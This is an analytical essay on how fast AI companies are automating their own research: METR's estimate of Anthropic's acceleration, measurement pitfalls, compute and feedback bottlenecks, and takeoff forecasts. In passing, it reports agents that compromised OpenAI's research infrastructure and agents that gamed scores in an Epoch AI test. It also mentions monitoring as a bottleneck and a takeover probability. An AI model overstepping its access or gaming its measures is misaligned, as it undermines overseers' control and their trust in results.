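Anthropic also says in *When AI builds itself* that handing a growing share of AI development to AI systems is speeding up its work. METR tested that statement from inside the company and published its findings on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, doing the work of about two and a half full-time people. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use.

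METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was very uncertain, and said that a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times wouldn't be surprising.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into a single score. METR compared how fast the score rose in two periods:

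acceleration = yearly gain since October 2025 ÷ yearly gain before then

The result was 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At that rate, Anthropic progressed nearly twice as fast as before. But other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that adding recent unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

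A faster pace doesn't have to come from AI. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current increase, and that other causes probably mattered in late 2025. If the pace doubled and AI supplied 80% of the increase, then without AI the company would have progressed at

1 + 0.2 × (2 − 1) = 1.2 times

its earlier pace. METR is more confident about one negative finding, which is that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration.

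The speed-up came mainly from agents working with people. METR found that AI working alone couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, though researchers described "signs of life". This fits the InnovationEval results, in which agents working alone failed to invent a useful method. Agents that can't invent a training method can still save researchers a great deal of time by building and debugging the methods that researchers invent.

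Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic could remove any non-public information from METR's text, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so even a reader who saw everything might reach a different estimate. The benchmarks are also limited, because Anthropic's models now score near the top of many of them and good results on well-specified tasks may not carry over to messier work.

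There are also some reasons to trust the estimate. METR took no payment from Anthropic beyond free use of its models for the study, and Mowshowitz writes that the team hadn't expected to find a substantial acceleration. Anthropic's private figures were similar. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company publicly put the speed-up from AI at less than twofold in an August document. In the unpublished version, the company's central estimate was only slightly under two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators.

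The difference between 1.97 and 2 is tiny compared with the uncertainty, but it matters for Anthropic's safety rules, which set an early-warning threshold for automated research. METR agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed that threshold (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026).

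### Why eight times the code isn't eight times the research

OpenAI's figure of 3.1 agent-workdays for every human research day measures only how long the agents run, as Popular AI (2026) points out in *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day*. An agent that spends eight hours on a useless experiment adds a full workday to the total, far more than one that finds a bug in ten minutes. The figure is easy to misread as a measure of output, and Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, described it as more than three days of research output for every day that people work.

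Counting code has similar problems. Anthropic reported that its staff merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had between 2021 and 2024. Suppose a project used to take ten days, with five spent on coding and five on everything else, such as choosing experiments and interpreting results. If agents make the coding 8 times as fast, the project takes

5 + 5 ÷ 8 ≈ 5.6 days

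The researcher finishes projects about 1.8 times as fast and produces about 1.8 times as much code. Even if coding took no time, projects would finish only twice as fast. So if people merge 8 times as much code, either other work has also become much faster, researchers now use code in place of other work, or a lot of the new code is less useful than the old.

In a July note, METR (2026) explored how much each explanation might matter. Agents may write more than twice as much code as a person to do the same thing. Researchers may also ask for minor tools they would never have written themselves, worth only 5% to 20% as much as their normal code. Some may just enjoy building things. One version of the calculation, which assumes that AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code, implies that a researcher's total output rose by a factor of 2.33 to 2.66. Some METR staff dispute assumptions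 behind this estimate, but it shows how an eightfold increase in code could correspond to a much smaller increase in research.

Even that increase may not speed up the company's progress by the same amount. A researcher with twice as many good ideas still shares the same GPUs with everyone else. METR notes that Anthropic put its overall research speed-up at "well short of" a factor of 2 when it released its Mythos model, which is consistent with individual researchers getting more than twice as much done.

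METR (2026) surveyed AI users in May and asked separately how much faster they worked and how much more valuable their work became. The two can differ because people take on extra tasks that AI does quickly but that weren't worth doing before. OpenAI's November report lists lines of code, experiments and its own capability index as "outputs", but only the index measures whether its models got better.

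### What holds researchers back

Training runs can take days or weeks, but OpenAI's September figures show little sign that researchers sit idle while they wait. A growing number of researchers run at least four agents at once, so they can work on one project while another is training. Agents also watch the runs so that people don't have to. Waiting still matters when the next decision depends on a run's result, and adding agents can't shorten that delay. OpenAI counts experiments but doesn't report how long they take, so the record number could be mostly short ones.

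An unplanned test provides better evidence that computing power is scarce. On 7 August, OpenAI found signs that its new Astra model might have critical hacking abilities, and moved work on it to more secure systems. Over the next week, the number of GPUs assigned to RL on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, while the number assigned to other models rose by 17.2%. That increase offset about 85% of the fall. These figures imply that Astra-class work had used about a quarter of the GPUs, so total use fell by only about 2%. Researchers evidently had other experiments ready to run, as we would expect if they normally have to compete for GPUs.

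However, progress can speed up even when computing is scarce. METR found that Anthropic had accelerated without faster growth in training compute, so the company must have got more from the computing it had. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, though the analysis behind that judgement isn't public. OpenAI expects computing to become a more important limit as agents remove other limits.

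The agents themselves use computing power that could have gone to experiments. At $2 per GPU-hour, $7,000 would buy 3,500 GPU-hours, more than Epoch AI gave each agent for its whole search in InnovationEval. Even if OpenAI's own cost is only a third of the customer price, its heaviest users' agents use more than 1,000 GPU-hours' worth of computing a day.

Checking agents' work could take up a large part of a researcher's day. At 3.1 agent-workdays per person, each researcher's agents produce almost 25 hours of work a day. If checking takes a tenth as long as the work, a researcher needs about two and a half hours a day for it. OpenAI's intervention counts suggest that longer tasks need considerable oversight, but an intervention could be anything from a one-line correction to an afternoon of debugging. The counts also exclude the time a researcher spends reading work that turns out to be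 fine.

A company could recover some of that time by training a model on the corrections. An engineer could save the starting state of a delegated task and the result that the researcher finally accepted. The model could then attempt the task many times, with a grader comparing each attempt to the accepted result, so the researcher would need to check the work only once. As with SWE-bench, though, the grader might reject a good solution that differs from the accepted one.

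Companies also have to check that agents are behaving safely, and this has already delayed research. On 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down the container service it used for training. It paused RL for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Kahn reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects confidence in monitoring to become an increasingly important bottleneck for AI progress. Faster experiments wouldn't remove that bottleneck and would give the monitors more to check.

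OpenAI says that people still set its research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide when to scale up a system. The small share of planning in agents' output fits this, but it's weak evidence because OpenAI measured the share in tokens. An agent might need 200 tokens to recommend abandoning a project and 200,000 to write the code for the next one, so planning would look minor even if researchers followed every recommendation. Better evidence would be how often researchers adopted directions that agents proposed, and how those projects turned out a year later.

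## What feedback cost implies for the speed of takeoff

Slow feedback could delay the start of a takeoff and also slow it down once it begins. Before an AI company can automate its research, it has to train models to do that research, which requires trustworthy scores on research tasks. Once the research is automated, the AI researchers still have to run experiments to find out which of their ideas work, and some experiments take weeks no matter who designs them.

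An AI researcher can be quick to train but slow to make progress, or the reverse. A company might train an excellent AI researcher on five-minute experiments, then have to wait three weeks for each result that matters. Or it might need until 2035 to teach a model good research judgement, then progress very quickly because the model wastes few experiments.

### The forecasts

In the August 2026 Dwarkesh Podcast episode, Greenblatt expected AI research to be fully automated fairly late, around 2030 or 2031, and four or five years' worth of progress to follow in a single year.

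Two forecasts from November put the start earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) give the AI Futures Project's view that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. This milestone is roughly the point when a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) explains a change of mind since the August debate with Greenblatt.

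| | AI that can take over AI research | AI that matches or beats top experts in nearly every field |
|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt | around 2030 or 2031 | probably within a year after that |
| Lifland and colleagues | likely in 2027 | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
| Patel | within a couple of years, possibly months | by 2030 |

Ege Erdil, who co-wrote Mechanize's estimate of training costs and now works at Google DeepMind, is more doubtful. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), he gave an intelligence explosion a 10–20% chance over the next three years, while Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project put it above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

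Kokotajlo and Erdil disagree mainly about what happens after AI takes over the research. Kokotajlo expects that better AIs would use a fixed supply of computing power and real-world data so much more efficiently that progress would feed on itself for a long time. Erdil thinks the evidence for this is too weak to justify much confidence.

Even a small chance of a very fast takeoff matters a lot. According to *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Christiano, a pioneer of training AI on human feedback, sees a one-in-three chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year if nobody slows down.

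### Can small experiments produce an AI researcher?

Greenblatt thinks AI research is in some ways easier to train on than mathematics. Someone trying to make training twice as fast can see when they are halfway there, while someone trying to prove a theorem often can't tell how close they are. Machine learning improvements also tend to add up without interfering with one another, so training can reward a model for each one it finds. SDPO, the training method in Epoch AI's test, is a partial exception, because its two kinds of feedback helped much more together than separately.

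Some of the small tasks can involve large models. A company can have its agents do short fine-tuning runs, which cost far less than training a large model from scratch. It can also plant a subtle bug in a training program and reward an agent for finding it. The company already knows the answer, and engineers can demonstrate many such bugs with little computing. Finding such bugs could be valuable, since Patel has heard that they ruined several large training runs. When an agent makes a useful discovery in its ordinary work, the company can turn that experiment into another training task.

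Greenblatt thinks decisions about very large experiments are the hardest part of AI research to check, because a company gets only a few tries. It can get more tries by training smaller models more often. Greenblatt suspects companies already do this, giving up some final performance to learn faster. As evidence, Greenblatt notes that a million tokens of output cost about $30 from GPT-4 and about $50 from Claude Mythos, a small increase for several years of scaling.

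The August debate also returned to scaling laws, Patel's example of an important idea that a grader would have struggled to reward in advance. Greenblatt replied that machine learning is a shallow field compared with mathematics, and that anyone can explain scaling laws quickly. Greenblatt thinks AIs lack a feel for details, such as which training approaches are likely to work and how to choose the settings. An idea that is easy to explain can still be hard to find, but other researchers can test it soon after someone proposes it, so feedback would come much faster than it did for group theory.

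Patel changed position mainly because of how fast AI progressed in mathematics. In 2023, models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers. In autumn 2026, one took 88 hours to solve a Millennium Prize problem, among the most famous open questions in the subject. Patel accepts Toby Ord's observation that AI has shown little sign of asking powerful questions or founding new fields, but thinks this matters less in AI research. Mathematicians want to understand their subject, and a long list of proofs doesn't necessarily help them do that, whereas an AI company wants a better model and will use a method even if nobody understands it.

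Cindy Wu objected that this skips the hardest step, which is defining a measure that captures what the company wants and that the model can't exploit. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, answers with several candidates, including the error on text held back from training, how quickly a model masters an unfamiliar video game, how many open mathematical problems it solves, and whether a model trained only on very old texts can work out general relativity.

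All of these can be checked, but some checks take much more time and work than others. A program can measure the error on held-back text as soon as a training run ends. In Cotra's example, judging how well a model learns an unfamiliar game takes about an hour of play. The relativity test requires a company to train a whole model on old texts before it gets a single score, and nearly every early attempt would probably fail.

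Wu's worry about exploitation also fits the evidence, since Epoch AI's agents tried to get lucky scores even with a clear measure. A company can block each trick it discovers, but better models may keep finding new ones.

### How much weight can METR's estimate bear?

The AI Futures Project relied most on METR's study of Anthropic. METR's central estimates are that Anthropic is progressing at 2 times its old pace and would be progressing at 1.2 times that pace without AI, so AI makes progress about 1.7 times as fast (2 ÷ 1.2). Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the AI Futures Project's forecasting model had given less than a 4% chance of such a large speed-up by November.

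Lifland and colleagues used several methods to estimate when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive. Extending the recent improvement in AI's research taste in a straight line gave July or September 2027, depending on how they treated uncertainty. Extending employees' own estimates of how much AI helps them gave mid-2028. Their full model, restricted to scenarios that match the 1.7 figure, gave a median of February 2027.

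These methods agree fairly well, but several depend on the same uncertain estimate. At the low end of METR's range, where pace rises 1.3-fold, AI's contribution would be only about 1.2-fold (1.3 ÷ 1.06). Salvaggio adds in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) that the study appeared shortly before Anthropic was due to go public.

The straight-line method also assumes that research taste, the skill with the slowest feedback, will keep improving at its recent rate. Some evidence suggests that AI is taking on more responsibility. Patel cites Anthropic's report that Claude led more than 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. But leading work is different from deciding that the company should pursue it, and OpenAI's agents still did very little high-level planning.

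Slow feedback therefore seems more likely to delay the last part of automation than the first. Companies can already train models to write code, find bugs and run small experiments. If they also need a model to decide how to use three months of their computing power, they will have few examples to train it on, so its performance will depend on how well its skills carry over from smaller decisions.

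### How waiting limits a fast researcher

Suppose a research cycle takes ten weeks. A researcher spends six of them planning, writing code, fixing bugs and interpreting results, and the other four waiting for experiments to finish. If AI does the six weeks of work ten times as fast, the cycle still takes 4.6 weeks.

The general formula is

speed-up = 1 ÷ (w + (1 − w) ÷ S)

where w is the share of the original cycle that AI cannot shorten, and S is how many times faster the rest becomes. Here w is 0.4 and S is 10.

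| | Waiting | Other work | Whole cycle | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 4 weeks | 6 weeks | 10 weeks | 1 |
| Other work 10 times as fast | 4 weeks | 0.6 weeks | 4.6 weeks | 2.2 |
| Other work 100 times as fast | 4 weeks | 0.06 weeks | 4.06 weeks | 2.5 |
| Other work 10 times as fast, half the waiting | 2 weeks | 0.6 weeks | 2.6 weeks | 3.8 |

However fast the AI becomes, the cycle still includes four weeks of waiting, so it can't speed up by more than a factor of 2.5. Once the other work is ten times as fast, halving the waiting helps far more than speeding up that work by another factor of ten. A company could halve the waiting by replacing some long experiments with smaller proxy experiments, as long as the proxy results predict the results of the full experiments.

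Speeding up the other work tenfold is plausible, at least for engineering. Lambert (2026), in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, expects models to be superhuman at engineering large GPU systems within a few years. Lambert thinks this will make experiments far easier but won't make the resulting models dramatically different in nature.

The 40% is only an illustration, and OpenAI's reports don't give the share of a research cycle that its staff spend waiting. But the formula shows what a very fast takeoff would require. Greenblatt estimates that fitting five years of AI progress into one would take about eight years' worth of progress in algorithms and data, because the company couldn't expand its computing power as much in one year as in five. Under the formula, an eightfold speed-up is possible only if unavoidable waiting takes up less than an eighth of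 the original cycle. Otherwise, the extra speed has to come from something the formula leaves out.

### What the formula leaves out

While one experiment runs, an AI researcher can start others. A company with ten independent projects could get ten results every 4.6 weeks instead of one, if it had enough GPUs. Running experiments in parallel doesn't help when each one depends on the last. Five successive experiments that each require four weeks of waiting take at least 20 weeks, even with a million AI researchers.

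An AI researcher with better judgement might need fewer experiments in that chain, because it could skip runs it would learn little from and catch bugs before they spoil a result. If it needs only half as many cycles to make a discovery, the speed-up in the first example rises from 2.2 to 4.3. Greenblatt thinks researchers in 2022 would have progressed faster if they could have run each experiment without bugs as soon as they thought of it.

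The history of machine learning offers some support for this. Patel recounts AI researcher Sholto Douglas's argument that people could have invented the transformer two years earlier. Greenblatt similarly thinks researchers could have gotten interesting results by using RL to train GPT-3 to reason, years before companies did this at scale. If they are right, researchers had enough computing power but lacked the right idea or the skill to make it work.

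In August, Patel asked why progress had so often come only with more computing power if intelligence was what researchers lacked. Greenblatt answered that plentiful computing power lets people succeed despite poor settings and imperfect code. More careful researchers could therefore manage with less computing power, but only up to a point.

More computing power would also change the calculation, since it lets a company run more experiments at once and can shorten those that split easily among many GPUs. On the other hand, the formula assumes that each cycle yields as much progress as the last, whereas good ideas usually become harder to find. It also leaves out the time people spend checking their AI researchers' work.

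### How far can extra researchers replace computing?

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses a more flexible formula from economics:

speed = (½ × computing^ρ + ½ × research labour^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Computing and labour both start at 1, and ρ (rho) describes how easily one can replace the other. When ρ is negative and computing stays fixed, adding labour helps less and less, and the speed of progress approaches a limit of 2^(−1/ρ). The table shows how much faster progress becomes for different values of ρ.

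| ρ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 6 |
| −0.2 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 3.0 | 18 | 1,024 |

The waiting formula is the special case where ρ is −1, and setting w to one half gives exactly the first row. This case is pessimistic because the company cannot reorganise its work around cheap labour and scarce computing.

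Epoch AI points to a study of American manufacturing that implies a ρ of −0.4, which would limit progress to about six times its current speed. Forethought thinks the value for AI research is probably between −0.2 and 0. An AI company can run smaller experiments, stop unpromising ones early or design better ones, whereas a washing-machine factory can't shrink its production line. The economic studies also measured the effect of having more workers, while AI researchers could become smarter and faster as well as more numerous. When a new algorithm halves the computing an experiment needs, the company can run twice as many on the same machines.

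A sceptic can reply that only experiments close to full size matter, and that a company with fixed computing power can't run more of them. Forethought answers that progress in algorithms didn't slow over the past decade, even though the world could run fewer and fewer of these experiments because the largest training runs grew faster than the supply of computing power.

That answer is only partly convincing. The largest training runs kept growing throughout the decade, so researchers kept reaching sizes at which new methods began to help. Gundlach and colleagues attributed most of the progress they could explain to methods that help more as models grow. If computing power stayed fixed, AI researchers would lose some of the gains that come with larger models just as they began to work much faster.

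Forethought roughly estimates a 10–40% chance that better software could, within a year, have the same effect as at least 100,000 times more training compute, even if computing power is limited. Erdil's 10–20% estimate overlaps with this, but it also accounts for whether AI automates the research in the next three years, while Forethought's takes that automation as given.

Current measurements can't establish where the speed-up will stop. With ten times the labour, the speed-up in the table varies only from 1.8 to 3.0, although the limits range from 2 to more than 1,000. AI's estimated 1.7-fold contribution at Anthropic shows that waiting hasn't prevented a substantial speed-up, but it is consistent with every row.

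### Fields whose feedback stays physical

Even a very fast takeoff in AI research might not spread quickly to other fields. For example, a greenhouse experiment might need 180 days for the crop to grow and another 20 days for people to plan it and analyze the results. If AI made the planning and analysis ten times as fast, the whole cycle would fall from 200 days to 182, making it only about 1.1 times as fast. Better choices about what to grow could save far more time, because avoiding one unnecessary crop saves half a year.

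Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that automating AI research won't quickly produce AI that excels at everything. Reed starts from the claim that nobody gets good at most things without practice. The internet contains a great deal of programmers' actual work, in the form of code, but for most jobs it contains only descriptions and advice. Training on these is like learning chess from commentary instead of games. Learning more from each example doesn't help if the relevant examples don't exist.

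Reed also doubts that AI companies can simulate the missing practice. An isolated research department might improve a model's score on a test of political skill without knowing whether the model could win an election. In markets, some of the necessary information doesn't exist until real customers respond to a real product. Reed compares this with preparing for Twilight Imperium, a board game that takes about 12 hours, where plans made alone over several weeks tend to fail within minutes of meeting the other players.

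One reply is that the AI could learn on the job. Greenblatt proposes training models in many environments where they have to understand an unfamiliar situation, use limited resources and recover from mistakes. The model would then need to be able to find out quickly how a particular chip factory works, rather than know it in advance. Greenblatt estimates that current models can understand a large codebase in an hour about as well as a person who has worked on it for a few weeks, while models from a year or two earlier matched a person who had worked on it for about a day. Current models still don't match someone who has worked on it for two years.

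Reed responds that a company can't develop a good method for learning on the job without a varied set of real problems to test it on. Codebases are also an unusually easy case, because everything the model needs to read is already in the computer.

Patel answers that learning methods often work far beyond the problem that inspired them. Researchers invented the transformer to improve translation, but it also proved good at generating text and images. Patel also helped run a study of pre-training, which found that better data explained more of the progress than better model designs did. Reed treats the importance of data as a reason for doubt, but Patel says the improvements came mainly from filtering existing text and generating artificial text, which AI researchers can do without experts in other fields. That is a good answer where useful text already exists, but these methods don't give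 models practice at work that nobody has recorded.

In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* (Cotra and Narayanan), the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan makes the related argument that AI systems can learn to handle unusual cases, but must do much of that learning inside real organisations doing real tasks. Companies must wait for such cases to occur, and their customers may not want to be test subjects. Some mistakes are also more serious than others. A poor research summary wastes a few minutes, whereas a shopping agent that makes a poor decision spends someone's money.

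Ajeya Cotra asked what would happen if skills learned from games, code and simulations transferred well to this kind of work. Narayanan agreed that strong transfer would count against the speed limit, and said that an agent reliable enough to plan a wedding would be very convincing evidence, even if it were too slow and expensive to sell. Narayanan would also change position on how suddenly the effects could reach the rest of the world if there were evidence that AI companies were letting their systems lead teams and handle large sums of money.

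Robot learning suggests that transfer can reduce the need for physical practice without removing it, because the robots that improved within hours had first learned from a great many human demonstrations. Erdil expects full automation much later than the others do, but still predicts that by 2027 AI will control robots well enough to fold laundry at roughly human speed.

Greenblatt thinks AI could transform the world without mastering every field. It could be poor at politics and still design better chips, factories and robots, then use them to build more computing power. Patel compares this with arriving in the eighteenth century able to build steamships but unable to follow the debates in parliament.

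This argument narrows the question, but the physical delays remain. Engineers can simulate much of a chip's design, but they still have to build factories, make the chips and test them. If a production trial takes three months, four trials in a row take a year. AI could choose better trials and run several side by side, and the first useful results might make the next ones cheaper. How quickly that process speeds up depends on how many factories and robots are available at the start, as well as on how clever the AI is.

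If Reed and Narayanan are right, a company with a fully automated research department would still need customers, because the customers' work would provide problems and results that the company's models lacked. Hospitals, manufacturers and armies that keep detailed records of their work would then have more bargaining power than they may realise. Cotra worries about the opposite case, in which companies use AI almost entirely to improve AI, and most people see little change until a far more capable system is released.
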